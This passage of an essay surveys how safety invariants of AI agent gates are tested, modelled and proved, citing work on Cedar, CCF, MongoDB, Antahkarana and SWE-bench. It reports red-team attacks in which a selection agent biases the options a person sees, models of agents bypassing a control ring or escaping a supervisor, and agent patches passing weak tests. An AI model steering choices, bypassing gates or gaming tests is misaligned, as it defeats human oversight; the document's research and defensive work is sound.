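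A conformance suite makes this kind of comparison repeatable, since every new implementation has to pass the same tests. The 27 scenarios in *ACM* could become one, because each has an expected result and other developers can run them. In many scenarios the correct result is a refusal, such as when someone tries an invalid change of status or leaves out a required component.

All 27 scenarios eventually gave the expected results on all three frameworks. This is good evidence that the converters work, but it falls well short of the IETF's standard. After conversion, all three configurations go through the same central program, so a mistake there would produce the same wrong answer on all three. The rules, scenarios and program also come from the same study, and the paper acknowledges that they may all share an assumption. An implementation by a second team working only from the text would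 be a better check.

### Letting people attack it

Critics can also try to break a published program. At the bank Santander, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026, *Towards Selection as Power*) attacked their own design for an agent that helps a person choose between options. Such an agent could steer the person by leaving out good options or scoring them unfairly, even if it never took a forbidden action. So in this design, a fixed program lists the options and the agent only scores them. Another program then decides which options the person sees, partly by lottery, and the lottery's random numbers stay secret until the agent has finished scoring.

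The researchers tested five kinds of attack on 15 tasks from three banking scenarios, and repeated the experiments with individual safeguards altered or switched off. An attack counted as successful if it biased what the person saw without triggering a block. With every safeguard on, 45.3% of attacks succeeded. Across all configurations, attacks that exaggerated the spread of the scores succeeded 83.3% of the time on average, while attempts to manipulate the order of presentation never succeeded.

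| Change to the safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 45.3% |
| Agent sees the random numbers in advance | 45.3% |
| No limit on the spread of scores | 49.3% |
| No rule requiring a variety of options | 57.3% |
| Much stricter risk limit | 0%, because the system blocked everything |

Hiding the random numbers did not change the overall rate, although de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz report that it helped against the one attack that tries to exploit those numbers. They ran few trials of each combination, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

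The design is meant to stop the agent from guaranteeing a particular outcome, and the researchers conclude that it does. Yet the most favoured candidate reached the person in more than 81% of runs on average, by the paper's measure of concentration. A small number of runs can't reliably distinguish a candidate that always gets through from one that nearly always does. Still, the results are useful to a buyer in a way that a bare statement of the invariants is not, because they show that the agent could influence the choice much of the time even though the researchers regard the invariants as empirically validated.

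### Safeguards that do nothing

A program can also contain a safeguard that runs but has no effect. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) describe a system that stores what AI agents remember and keeps different users' memories apart. They found ten mechanisms that they had built correctly and connected to the live system but that had no effect, or none that anyone could observe. The software reported no errors. An earlier paper had presented one of the ten, which was supposed to forget less trusted memories sooner, as a working feature.

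Another was a learner meant to work out which search methods retrieve useful memories. It keeps a success score and a failure score for each option and prefers options with a higher share of successes. Each of 5,657 uses had added half a point to both scores, so none of the 459 options had moved from its starting estimate. Two components used different identifiers for the same things, so feedback never reached the learner, and the software recorded the missing feedback as a neutral result.

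Bhardwaj and colleagues now check whether a learner's estimates have changed after a given number of observations. They tested the repair by changing only the identifiers. With the old mismatch, 120 retrievals changed none of the estimates, while with matching identifiers every estimate in use changed. In a control run without feedback, the estimates correctly stayed the same.

This strongly supports examining running systems. A proof about a model in which feedback always arrives would not have found the fault, and the researchers found it by looking at the data the real program had stored. But the fault shows how long a broken mechanism can go unnoticed in a working program.

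The researchers therefore try to design each reliability test so that it would fail if the mechanism did nothing. For a spending gate, a tester could send a payment over the limit and confirm that it is refused, then switch off the gate and send the payment again. If the payment still failed, something else must have blocked it, and the first refusal would not be evidence that the gate works.

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 11 such tests 200 times each, and the system upheld the required property in 2,199 of 2,200 runs. The exception involved a check that refuses a write request if the user's profile has changed since the request began. The component that writes to the database was briefly unavailable, and the check had not made a wrong decision. They warn that the figure can't be used to estimate how often the system fails, because the repetitions are not independent. No single experiment covers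 the whole path from a request to its final effect. The full set of admission checks also applies only to the main routes for storing memories, and other routes are still adopting it, so the tests can't establish complete mediation for the whole system.

### When the program becomes the standard

Developers who build on a reference implementation may copy its unintended behaviour. Once enough software depends on that behaviour, correcting it would break the software.

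Bitcoin is an extreme case, because its rules are effectively whatever its original program accepts. A mistake in that program makes one kind of signature check use up an extra item of data, so every compatible program has to expect the useless item. In March 2013 a new version accepted a large block of transactions that many older copies rejected, because their database could lock only a limited number of records at once. Nobody had realised that this limit was effectively one of the currency's rules. The network split into two incompatible histories for several hours, until enough miners went back to the older version.

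Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the record-keeping part of the Agent Governance Toolkit, labels its sections to avoid this. Sections marked "Pure Specification" bind every implementation, while those marked "Default Implementation" describe Microsoft's own program, and other developers may substitute anything that meets the binding requirements. For example, every implementation must support some form of permanent storage, but it doesn't have to use the file format Microsoft chose.

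The binding sections include details of the program anyway. They require a dedicated background thread and list the names of Microsoft's configuration variables. Even the lowest of the three conformance levels refers to a component by its name in Microsoft's code. A developer who designed the same safeguards differently might have to copy these choices to claim conformance.

Early choices can also limit the invariants that a system keeps. The specification requires any change to a past log entry to be detectable. It relies on hashes, short fingerprints calculated from an entry's contents, and each entry includes the hash of the one before it. Version 1.0 calculates the hash from nine fields, which do not include the approver's identity or the policy version because adding them would stop existing logs from passing verification. Someone could therefore change the recorded approver without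 changing the hash. Microsoft warns readers about this and plans to add both fields to the hash in version 1.1. The nine fields also leave out the policy's decision, such as "allow" or "deny". An implementation could pass every test of the nine-field formula and still break the stated invariant.

Another pair of requirements would be hard to test. The system must capture every event relevant to governance, but when the queue of events waiting for export is full, it must discard the oldest rather than delay the agent. Microsoft's default queue holds 1,024 events, so if exports stopped, it would fill in about a tenth of a second at the 10,000 events a second that the specification requires the software to handle. The discarded events might survive in a separate log. If they don't, somebody has to decide which requirement takes priority, and writing the conformance test would force that decision.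 For now, developers who claim conformance have to pass the applicable tests "when available".

### Postponing a proof

Most of these projects do not argue that proof is unnecessary. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz specify their invariants formally but describe them as "empirically validated rather than machine-verified". They call work with model checkers and proof assistants a critical next direction, especially for safety-critical or regulated uses.

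*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* also leaves model checking to future work, along with its conformance suite. Its reference implementation, aos-core, covers selected parts of the architecture, and the paper says that aos-core does not define it. An example conformance statement describes aos-core as experimental and suited to a single machine or process. It lists policy checks, delegation records and audit events as implemented, and production-grade durability as unsupported or experimental. The paper reports no large-scale evaluation. It also warns that the invariants depend on honest declarations of each tool's effects, since a tool falsely declared to have none could bypass the rules for consequential actions.

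*ACM* gives a mathematical argument for one part of its design, the calculation of which components a change affects. Each component has an impact level on a finite scale. When one changes, the program may raise the levels of the components that depend on it, then of those that depend on them, and it never lowers a level. Because there are finitely many components and levels, the program must eventually stop. A higher level in one place also never leads to a lower level elsewhere, so the result does not depend on the order of the updates. In a test with 13 components, the full calculation found all nine affected components, while a search of direct dependencies found six. The argument does not cover the Python code, and the paper lists machine-checked proofs as future work.

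The other two projects are less explicit. Bhardwaj and colleagues plan more fault-injection tests across processes, machines and long-running deployments. Microsoft asks developers who claim conformance to pass tests and document their features and extensions, but not to provide a proof. Neither choice implies that a proof would add nothing.

Someone who wants to rely on tested code alone could ask for more evidence than these projects have reported. For a spending gate, a second team could write its own version from the specification, and both teams could run the same public tests, including requests that overlap in every possible order. Outsiders could then attack the gate while it controlled small amounts of real money. This evidence would come much closer to the scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind.

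## The case for a small model tied to the code

Testing overlapping requests in every possible order is easy in a model but hard on a real gate, where the tester has to control the timing of a database and a payment server. People who take the middle view therefore model only the part of the system that the safety claim depends on, such as the rule for approving payments, and have a program search the model for violations. They test the rest of the software in the usual way. Whenever the code changes, they also test that it still behaves as the model permits, since a search of the model is of little use if the running system behaves differently.

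### Searching a small model

In a model of the original spending gate, the one with the race, approval and payment are separate steps, and there are two requests, A and B, each for 60. A state consists of the status of both requests, the number on record and the money gone from the account. The search program starts with the initial state, lists every state one step away, then every new state one step from those, and continues until it finds no new states.

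| Steps from the start | New states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The gate has checked neither request |
| 1 | 2 | A approved, B still new |
| 2 | 3 | Both approved, no money gone |
| 3 | 4 | A paid, B approved, 60 gone |
| 4 | 1 | Both paid, 120 gone |

The model has 11 states, and one of them breaks the limit. The program visits states in order of their distance from the start, so the first violation it finds gives a shortest counterexample: approve A, approve B, pay A, pay B. A log from a failed test run might contain the same four steps among thousands of irrelevant ones. The same search on the repaired gate, which can reserve, pay and cancel, finds 18 states and no violation.

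A "no violation" result is reassuring only if the search could have found a violation. It could miss one if someone mistyped the invariant or built the model so that B can never arrive until A has finished. A team can guard against this by keeping a copy of the model with a deliberate fault and requiring the search to find it. For the repaired gate, the faulty copy might ignore reserved money when it checks a new request. If the invariant is that at most 100 leaves the account, the search should return four steps: reserve for A, reserve for B, pay A, pay B. If it finds nothing, the team can't rely on the "no violation" result for the correct model either.

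### Comparing the model with the code

Trace conformance is one way to tie the model to the gate's actual code. The real gate logs each step it takes, and a program replays the log through the model to check that the model permits every step. If the real gate still had the race, its log might begin with two reservations of 60. The model doesn't permit the second, so the check would fail there, even if one of the payments later fell through and the account stayed within its limit.

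Differential testing suits code that takes an input and returns an answer. If the model is also a program, a tester can run the model and the code on the same random inputs and compare the outputs. Any difference means at least one of them is wrong.

A third method is to generate tests from the model. A program lists the model's possible behaviours and turns each one into a test that the code has to pass. Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, explains that these tests find behaviour the model permits but the code cannot produce, whereas trace conformance finds behaviour in the code that the model does not permit. A gate that never did anything would pass trace conformance but fail the generated tests.

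### Antahkarana

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) applies several of these techniques to Antahkarana, an open runtime (the software in which agents run) for agents that learn and can propose changes to their own policy. Its gate, called the control ring, assigns each proposed action a verdict based on a risk score and the action's type. If the ring allows the action, it issues a single-use token tied to that action. The components that carry out actions refuse any action without a matching token.

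Soni modelled the verdicts, the tokens, the components that act, and a supervisor that can pause or stop an agent. Time in the model passes in ticks. The model has 291 reachable states, and an exhaustive search found that three core invariants hold in all of them. Soni also built a broken model for each invariant, and the search found the violation in all three.

| Invariant | Fault in the broken model | Length of the shortest counterexample |
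|---|---|---|
| No action takes effect without a valid, matching token from the same tick | An action bypasses the ring | 4 steps |
| An agent does nothing in any tick after the supervisor has paused or stopped it | An agent escapes the supervisor's control | 8 steps |
| Each token works only once | An agent reuses a token | 5 steps |

The search takes seconds and runs automatically when developers change the code. The test suite includes the three broken models, so it would fail if a later change left the checker unable to find these faults. Soni also supplies a TLA+ version so others can examine the same model with standard tools.

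To tie the model to the code, Soni replays recorded runs through the model and blocks a change if the model rejects any of them. The headline results, however, come from artificial runs. The model accepted one million synthetic runs that obeyed the rules and rejected a handmade run in which an action bypassed the ring. The acceptances suggest that the model is not too strict, and the rejection shows that the check can detect a bypass. Neither result measures how closely the real software follows the model. The evidence for that depends on how many real runs are checked and how varied they are. Simple monitors also test the invariants in the live system, but only on a sample of events.

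Soni then followed the runtime through six more releases as it gained long-term memory, parallel tool use, teams of sub-agents and a loop for improving its own abilities. The test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. One release added three features and needed no new invariants. The others added new families of invariants, most with their own small models. The memory model has 273 states, and one of its invariants is that deleting a fact also deletes everything derived from it. The self-improvement model has 72 states, and in it the system can adopt a change only after a verified gain. The new families include 37 broken models, and the checkers caught all of them.

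The self-improvement rules were also tested on real hardware. A small language model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70% on held-out questions, and the gate rejected a candidate change that made the model more confident without making it more accurate. Soni points out that this was one run with specific models.

Soni's main claim is that the original invariants held unchanged while the system grew. The evidence for this is less direct than it sounds, because if nobody changes the 291-state model, searching it again will give the same answer however much the surrounding code has changed. Only the trace checks, the ordinary tests and the live monitors could have revealed a new route around the ring. Soni's summary table also lists six invariants beside the 291-state figure, although the search covered only the three above.

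Soni acknowledges other limits. The search is exhaustive only for a small model of the coordination logic. The component that calculates the risk score is learned and lies outside that model, so the ring could issue a valid token for a harmful action that it scores as low-risk. Soni is also the paper's only author, and all the results are self-graded. Soni plans an open challenge for outside attackers and a long deployment with pass marks fixed in advance, but had completed neither when submitting the paper.

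### Cedar

Amazon's policy language, Cedar, has a much more thorough comparison between model and code. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action under stated conditions, and a request succeeds only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of Cedar's central parts, a short, readable model in Lean and a fast production version in Rust. The part that makes decisions takes 897 lines in Lean and 4,877 in Rust. The validator, which checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them, takes 532 lines in Lean and 6,702 in Rust.

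The team proved several properties of the Lean model for inputs of any size. For example, a policy that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it, and the order of the policies doesn't affect the result. The longest proof shows that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error, such as an attempt to use a person as a number. This matters for safety because Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error, so a faulty rule against large payments would silently stop forbidding them.

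The team also compares the Lean and Rust versions every day. A program generates random policies, data and requests, usually millions in a six-hour session, and checks that both versions give the same answers. For parts without a Lean model, the team tests general properties of the Rust code. One test prints a policy, reads it back in and checks that nothing has changed.

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
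|---|---|---|
| Writing the model and its proofs | 4 | On certain policies the validator never finished |
| Comparing the Rust code with the Lean model | 10 | The Rust code accepted a form of internet address that the model did not |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | The program that tidies the layout of policies deleted some comments |

The validator that never finished is a good example of what a proof can add to testing. Lean requires evidence that every recursive function stops, and the team found the bug while trying to provide that evidence. Random testing had missed the bug because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare.

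Errors in the model caused some of the disagreements between the two versions. In one case, the model rejected valid notation in internet addresses. In another, the two versions measured text length in different units, and the team dropped the feature because it would have confused users too.

Random inputs help only if they reach the interesting parts of the code. In a typical session, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were simply "true" or "false". The team added another generator, which reduced the share to 9.7%.

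Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their testing missed. One was in the Rust code for "in", an operation that checks, for instance, whether a user belongs to a group. A mistake there could give the wrong people access, but the generators never produced an input that revealed it. The proofs didn't catch it either, because they are about the Lean model. The team had considered proving the Rust code correct but judged that the available tools could not yet handle it. Running the Lean version in production would have removed the need to compare the two, but few developers know Lean and it lacks many useful libraries.

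Cedar policies now apply to AI agents as well as people. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts an agent's requests to use tools and checks each one against the operator's Cedar policies. Operators can write the rules in ordinary English, and the service converts them to Cedar. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that policies can also use the results of filters for problems such as harmful content. The proofs that Disselkoen and colleagues describe do not cover the filters or the conversion from English.

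Like NVIDIA's policy prover, Cedar deals with one request at a time. To enforce a limit on total spending, it would need other software to supply the total so far. Neither the Cedar proofs nor the comparison with Rust would reveal a race condition in that software.

### Smart casual verification

Microsoft engineers used a model to look for timing-dependent faults in the company's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), software that keeps matching copies of a log on several servers. The Azure Confidential Ledger service depends on it. One server leads, and the others can elect a replacement if it fails. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe adding a TLA+ model when CCF already had customers and 63,000 lines of C++. They call their mixture of formal modelling and ordinary testing "smart casual".

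An exhaustive search found the first serious bug after 48 hours on a 128-core machine. When one group of servers is replacing another, a new leader needs a majority in each group, but the code required only a majority of the two groups combined. Suppose that servers 3 to 7 are replacing servers 1 to 3. Servers 4 to 7 are a majority of all seven, so they could elect a leader without any votes from the old group. Servers 1 and 2 could elect another if they had not yet received notice of the change. The two leaders could then commit conflicting entries to the log. Nobody had noticed the bug because the operators had only ever added or removed one server at a time.

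The team then compared the model with runs of the real code. They added 15 logging statements and used a test program that ran the servers in a controlled order with a single clock. The logs left some things out, such as lost messages, so the checker had to look for any behaviour of the model that fitted the recorded steps. Because one match is enough, the checker could follow one possibility at a time instead of exploring them all together, which cut one kind of check from about an hour to less than a second.

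This comparison exposed a bug that let a server discard log entries the group needed to keep. The existing tests had already triggered the bug but passed because they did not check for it. The comparison checked the same runs against the model's rules at every step.

In another case, the comparison showed that a counter could go down in the code but not in the model. When the team changed the model to match the code, a random simulation found a sequence of 34 states that broke one of the main safety properties. The model also helped the team check repairs. Their first fix for a different bug passed every test and went into the product. Months later, after they made the model more accurate, a simulation showed that the fix was unsafe.

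Howard and colleagues found six serious bugs and fixed them before any affected customers. Five threatened safety, and the sixth could permanently stop the system from making progress.

Except under very tight bounds, exhaustive searches became too slow to run with every change, so the team mostly relies on random simulations of the model with a time limit. They abandoned a program that generated random tests for the code because it produced too few interesting runs. They also tried steering the simulations with a learning algorithm, but it did no better than settings chosen by hand.

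### MongoDB's two trials

An earlier attempt at trace conformance at the database company MongoDB failed. Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer (*eXtreme Modelling in Practice*, 2020) wanted to check hundreds of test runs against an existing TLA+ model of how database servers copy data from each other. After 10 weeks, they had compared runs from five handwritten tests and one randomized test. Only one of the handwritten tests passed, and they gave up.

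Much of the trouble came from recording what the servers did. Each server does many things at once, and it took about a month to find a way to log a consistent picture of its state. The model's designers had also simplified the system by assuming that there is never more than one leader, while real MongoDB servers can briefly have two. A randomized run violated the model after four steps because of a flaw the engineers already knew about, which left more than 2,600 later steps unchecked. Making the model more realistic in some respects increased it from 42,034 states to 371,368 and lengthened the search from 2 seconds to 14 minutes.

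The same project's second trial succeeded. Hirschhorn worked on a MongoDB product that synchronised data between mobile devices and a server. When two people change the same list, the software has to merge their edits so that everyone gets the same result. The rules for this took about 1,000 lines of C++, which Hirschhorn translated into TLA+ by hand. A search of the model crashed on one combination of edits. The cause was an infinite loop in the original code that a great deal of random testing had not found.

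After excluding the faulty operation, Hirschhorn generated 4,913 tests from the model, and the code passed them all. The tests covered every branch of the merging code, meaning both outcomes of each decision. The 36 handwritten tests had covered 21% of the branches, and about eight million random runs had covered 92%. The trial took one engineer a month.

The merging code was a much easier target than the servers, because it was a self-contained function and Hirschhorn had based the model directly on it. Howard and colleagues think the other trial's technique was also a problem. In their view, MongoDB's engineers could have used TLA+ to work out values missing from the logs and combined small steps in the model to match larger ones in the code. In 2025, Davis still considered trace checking worthwhile, but he would now record messages between servers, which are easier to observe than the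 servers' internal state, and fix every mismatch between model and code immediately.

A spending gate on a single server is more like the merging code than like MongoDB's database. Its decision depends on an amount and two numbers, and every request passes through one place where the program can log it. The gate would become more like the database if copies on different servers had to share one budget.

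### Bounds and upkeep

Supporters of full proof object that a bounded search can miss a fault just outside its bound. Suppose a team models the original spending gate with at most three requests of 30. The race is still there, but the total can't exceed 90, so the search finds no violation. A fourth request would bring the total to 120. The team would have to understand the fault already to be sure of choosing a large enough bound.

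One reply is that most design faults appear in small cases if the modeller picks awkward values. The computer scientist Daniel Jackson calls this assumption the small scope hypothesis. The evidence for it is mixed. The planted faults in Antahkarana took at most eight steps to find, but Soni chose those faults. One of the real faults in CCF needed a sequence of 34 states.

A better reply is that a model small enough to search is often small enough to prove correct, as the repaired gate and Cedar both show. Soni also intends to replace the search with an inductive proof. A proof answers the objection about the model, but the comparison with the code still covers only the runs and inputs that someone has tried, which is why it missed the bug in Cedar's "in" operation.

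People who would rather rely on tested code argue that a model is one more thing to maintain. Whenever developers change the gate's rules, they have to change the model too, and the model can contain mistakes of its own. MongoDB's engineers stopped partly because they expected each further model to take nearly as much work as the first.

That estimate was for abstract models of a very large system, written before anyone planned to compare them with code. Microsoft's experience was more encouraging. Comparing the first model with CCF took about two months of an engineer's time, including improvements to the tools, but a second, simpler model took about a week. Regular comparison can also reveal when developers have changed the code without updating the model, because a test run that exercises the change should fail. An outdated design document, by contrast, can go unnoticed for years.

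MongoDB's engineers hope that language models will eventually write the formal models. A formal model derived from the code is likely to reproduce the code's mistakes. Comparing the two would not reveal those mistakes, but searching the model might. Hirschhorn copied the infinite loop into TLA+ without noticing it, and the search found it.

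## What a passing test suite cannot show

Supporters of all three views run tests, but they disagree about how much a clean result supports an invariant. Simple statistics can settle part of this disagreement.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a gate decides wrongly on a fraction *p* of the requests it gets in real use. A tester picks *n* of those requests at random and sends them to the gate. Each one goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a clean result would be very surprising, which lets the tester rule out large values. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the one for which

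(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound simplifies to about 3/n. The confidence level is 95% because a tester who always uses this method will set the bound too low at most one time in 20.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate left | Failures a day at 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
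| 200 | 1.5% | Up to 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | Up to 60 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | Up to 1 |
| 3 million | One in a million | Up to 1 every ten days |

An invariant requires the true rate to be exactly zero. The rate may well be zero, but the bound stays above zero however large *n* is.

The runs also have to be independent. The 200 repetitions of each SuperLocalMemory test weren't independent, so they don't support even the 1.5% bound. Tallam's 5,000 random delegation chains support a bound of 0.06% for chains like the ones Tallam's program generated.

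Three million runs take little computing time. Microsoft's gate usually decides in under a tenth of a millisecond, so it could make three million decisions in about five minutes.

Aircraft engineers have a much harder target. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail, and would still wait 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

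Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but can process test inputs quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 32 years for a system that gets one input an hour, and about 16 days for one that gets one input a month. The exception doesn't apply to flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, but a gate that approves a few payments a day is much closer to it.

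They add that the tester must determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the test. This is easy for a spending limit, because a program can add up the payments, but somebody might have to read every email to check a rule against emailing confidential information to outsiders.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a program run for *t* hours without failure, they should put its chance of surviving another *s* hours at t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. To claim much better odds after the same 1,000 hours, an observer needs strong reasons beyond the test run to trust the program.

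Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the team needs another long run without failures after each repair. This is a minor burden for a gate that takes five minutes to retest.

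### Choosing the inputs

This arithmetic depends on drawing the test requests from real use. Suppose that one real request in 500 arrives while another payment is in progress, and that the gate mishandles every such request. A tester sends a million requests one at a time, and they all pass. The formula then gives a bound of three failures in a million, but at 100,000 actions a day the gate would fail 200 times daily. The formula is correct, but its bound applies only to requests like those tested, and none of those arrived during another payment.

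A tester can avoid this by sampling requests from the logs of a working system, though a new gate has no logs. Littlewood and Strigini report that industrial teams have sampled this way and that later use confirmed some of their predictions. They also warn that a program's record in one environment doesn't predict its record in another. For an agent's gate, the environment includes the language model, so an operator who switches models may change the mix of requests without touching the gate.

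An attacker who has read the test suite can choose requests unlike any in it, so a failure rate measured on ordinary requests does not bound the failures that attacker can cause.

### Rare orderings

Some faults, like the race in the spending gate, depend on timing as well as input. The traditional way to find them is stress testing. As *Testing Storage-System Correctness* (2026) explains, testers run a system under heavy load and rely on chance to produce the timings that trigger them.

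*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) showed how to do better. A program with *n* threads, or strands of work that run side by side, and *k* steps in total has roughly n^k possible orderings. For two threads and 100 steps, that is about 10^30. Random testing would have almost no chance of finding a fault that appeared in only one ordering, but most real faults depend on the order of only a few steps.

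Burckhardt and colleagues define a fault's depth as the smallest number of ordering constraints that will trigger it. The race in the spending gate has depth 2, because request A's check must come before B's payment and B's check must come before A's payment. To find faults of depth *d*, their scheduler gives each thread a random priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that can proceed. At *d* − 1 randomly chosen steps, it lowers the running thread's priority. They prove that, for a program with at most *n* threads and *k* steps, each run finds a given fault of depth *d* with probability at least 1/(*n* × *k*^(*d*−1)).

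For two threads, 1,000 steps and depth 2, the probability is at least one in 2,000. If the gate had such a race, 6,000 runs would miss it at most about 5% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. This bound doesn't depend on how often the ordering occurs in real use, so 6,000 clean runs are much stronger evidence than a clean stress test.

Whether the scheduler finds the race depends on the input. Two payments of 30 can't exceed 100 in any order, so it would never find the race with them. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) points out that this kind of testing explores the orderings of a fixed input, so a separate search has to vary the input. The scheduler also has to control every thread, so the test would need a simulated server in place of the payment company's.

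Ordinary test suites can miss many of these faults. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) ran 2,664 existing tests from three mature Java projects, Apache Kafka, Apache Lucene and Google Guava, under a controlled scheduler. It found 18 timing faults, which could make 371 of the tests fail under particular orderings. The projects' developers had confirmed 16 of the faults by the time of the paper. The tests already had suitable inputs and checks and lacked only the orderings needed to expose the faults. *REINS* (2026) uses an AI agent to read a program, identify orderings that might cause faults and steer the scheduler towards them. It found six previously unknown faults, three of which developers have confirmed.

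### Code that no test runs

Coverage tools report how much of a program the tests execute, usually as a share of its lines or branches. If no test cancels a payment, the report marks the cancellation code as untested.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming problems for AI coding agents. An agent's patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes one of these problems, in which a change to how the web framework Django escapes special characters also required a change to the code that turns web addresses into links. The tests checked the escaping function but never ran the link code, so a patch that omitted the second change passed.

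High coverage is weaker evidence than it seems. The spending gate's original rule has two branches, and the three tests in the introduction cover both, yet the rule still has the race condition and accepts negative amounts. A coverage report can't flag the missing check for negative amounts because it only measures code that exists.

A test may also run a faulty line with an input that doesn't reveal the fault. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from Django, where the program has to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used a password that was already text, so twenty-five patches from AI agents passed even though they left out the conversion.

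### Random inputs and planted faults

Property-based testing helps cover inputs the tester didn't think of. The tester writes a general rule, such as "At most 100 has left the account", and a program checks it against thousands of random sequences of requests. The tester doesn't have to work out the right answer to each request, and many tools reduce a failing sequence to a short one.

As with the random tests of Cedar, much depends on how the program generates its inputs. If it produces only positive amounts, it will never find the fault with negative ones. If it picks amounts evenly between 1 and a million, only one in 10,000 will be 100 or less, so the gate will refuse nearly everything and the rule will hold without being tested near the limit. The method also needs a rule that a program can check. The usual kind applies to one run at a time, but checking some properties, such as a secret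 having no influence on an agent's emails, requires comparing several runs.

Fuzzing is better suited to malformed inputs, such as a request with no amount or an amount 400 digits long. Many fuzzers keep and vary any input that reaches new code, so they test parts of a program that purely random inputs would rarely reach. Fuzzers can detect crashes on their own, but a gate that approves a payment it should refuse doesn't crash, so the tester still has to specify which payments the gate should refuse.

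Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. Richard De Millo and Richard Lipton, two of the critics of program proofs, helped introduce the method in 1978. A program makes slightly altered copies of the code, called mutants, and runs the suite on each one. If a mutant passes, the suite cannot detect that fault. In the spending gate, one mutant might change "at most 100" to "less than 100", which the test at exactly the limit would catch. Another might change the limit to 101, which the test for one more than the limit would catch.

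So the three tests do well by this measure too, but the race is still there. Mutation testing plants new faults in the code and measures whether the tests detect them, but it can't plant a fault that the code already has. Some mutants also don't change what the code does, so no test could catch them, and someone has to recognise them. For example, if all amounts are whole numbers, "less than 101" means the same as "at most 100".

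Yu and colleagues combined coverage and mutation testing on SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for code the original tests had missed, then write plausible but wrong patches and further tests to catch them. The 30 top-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The 19.8% figure is only as reliable as the new tests, which can reject correct code or accept wrong code.

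### Routes around the gate

Most tests of a gate send requests to it, so they would still pass if the agent had its own card number and could pay without going through the gate.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* argues that no request can bypass its gate, because the specification gives the software that moves the robot only one source of commands. This argument is sound for the design, but it doesn't rule out an engineer having left a maintenance connection open on a particular robot.

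*Proof of Execution* (2026) explicitly treats the completeness of the system's record as an assumption about the deployment and gives that assumption its own error term in the overall guarantee. It also shows that the assumption holds if only the component that carries out actions has the keys needed to act. An operator can check much of this directly by listing every key and everyone who can read it. Testers can also try to make a payment from inside the agent's sandbox without going through the gate, but this covers only the routes they think to try.

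*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) pairs each forbidden action with a similar permitted one to rule out refusals caused by something other than the expected safeguard. It counts a block as a success only if that safeguard intervened and the forbidden effect didn't happen.

### When the tests are wrong

The person who writes a program often writes its tests too, so any misunderstanding ends up in both. Suppose a developer of the spending gate assumes all payments are in euros. The code adds up the amounts and ignores the currency, and every test uses euros. An agent then tries to pay 90 British pounds, which is more than 100 euros, and the gate approves it. More tests by the same developer would probably have the same defect.

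A second author would help, but it is hard to measure how much. Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written programs fail on the same inputs partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. Butler and Finelli calculate how misleading the evidence can be. Suppose that separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a tester could watch for 100 years and most likely see nothing to suggest that the failures were related.

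OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives some idea of how often tests are wrong. Three experts had reviewed each problem before it entered the benchmark in 2024. The paper reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of cases.

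| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | The tests import a function by a name that the agent had no way of knowing |
| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | The description covers one of three reported faults, and the tests cover all three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so the share of flawed problems is probably lower in the rest of the benchmark. Still, the audit implies about 82 flawed problems, or one in six of the benchmark's 500, even if the others have no flaws.

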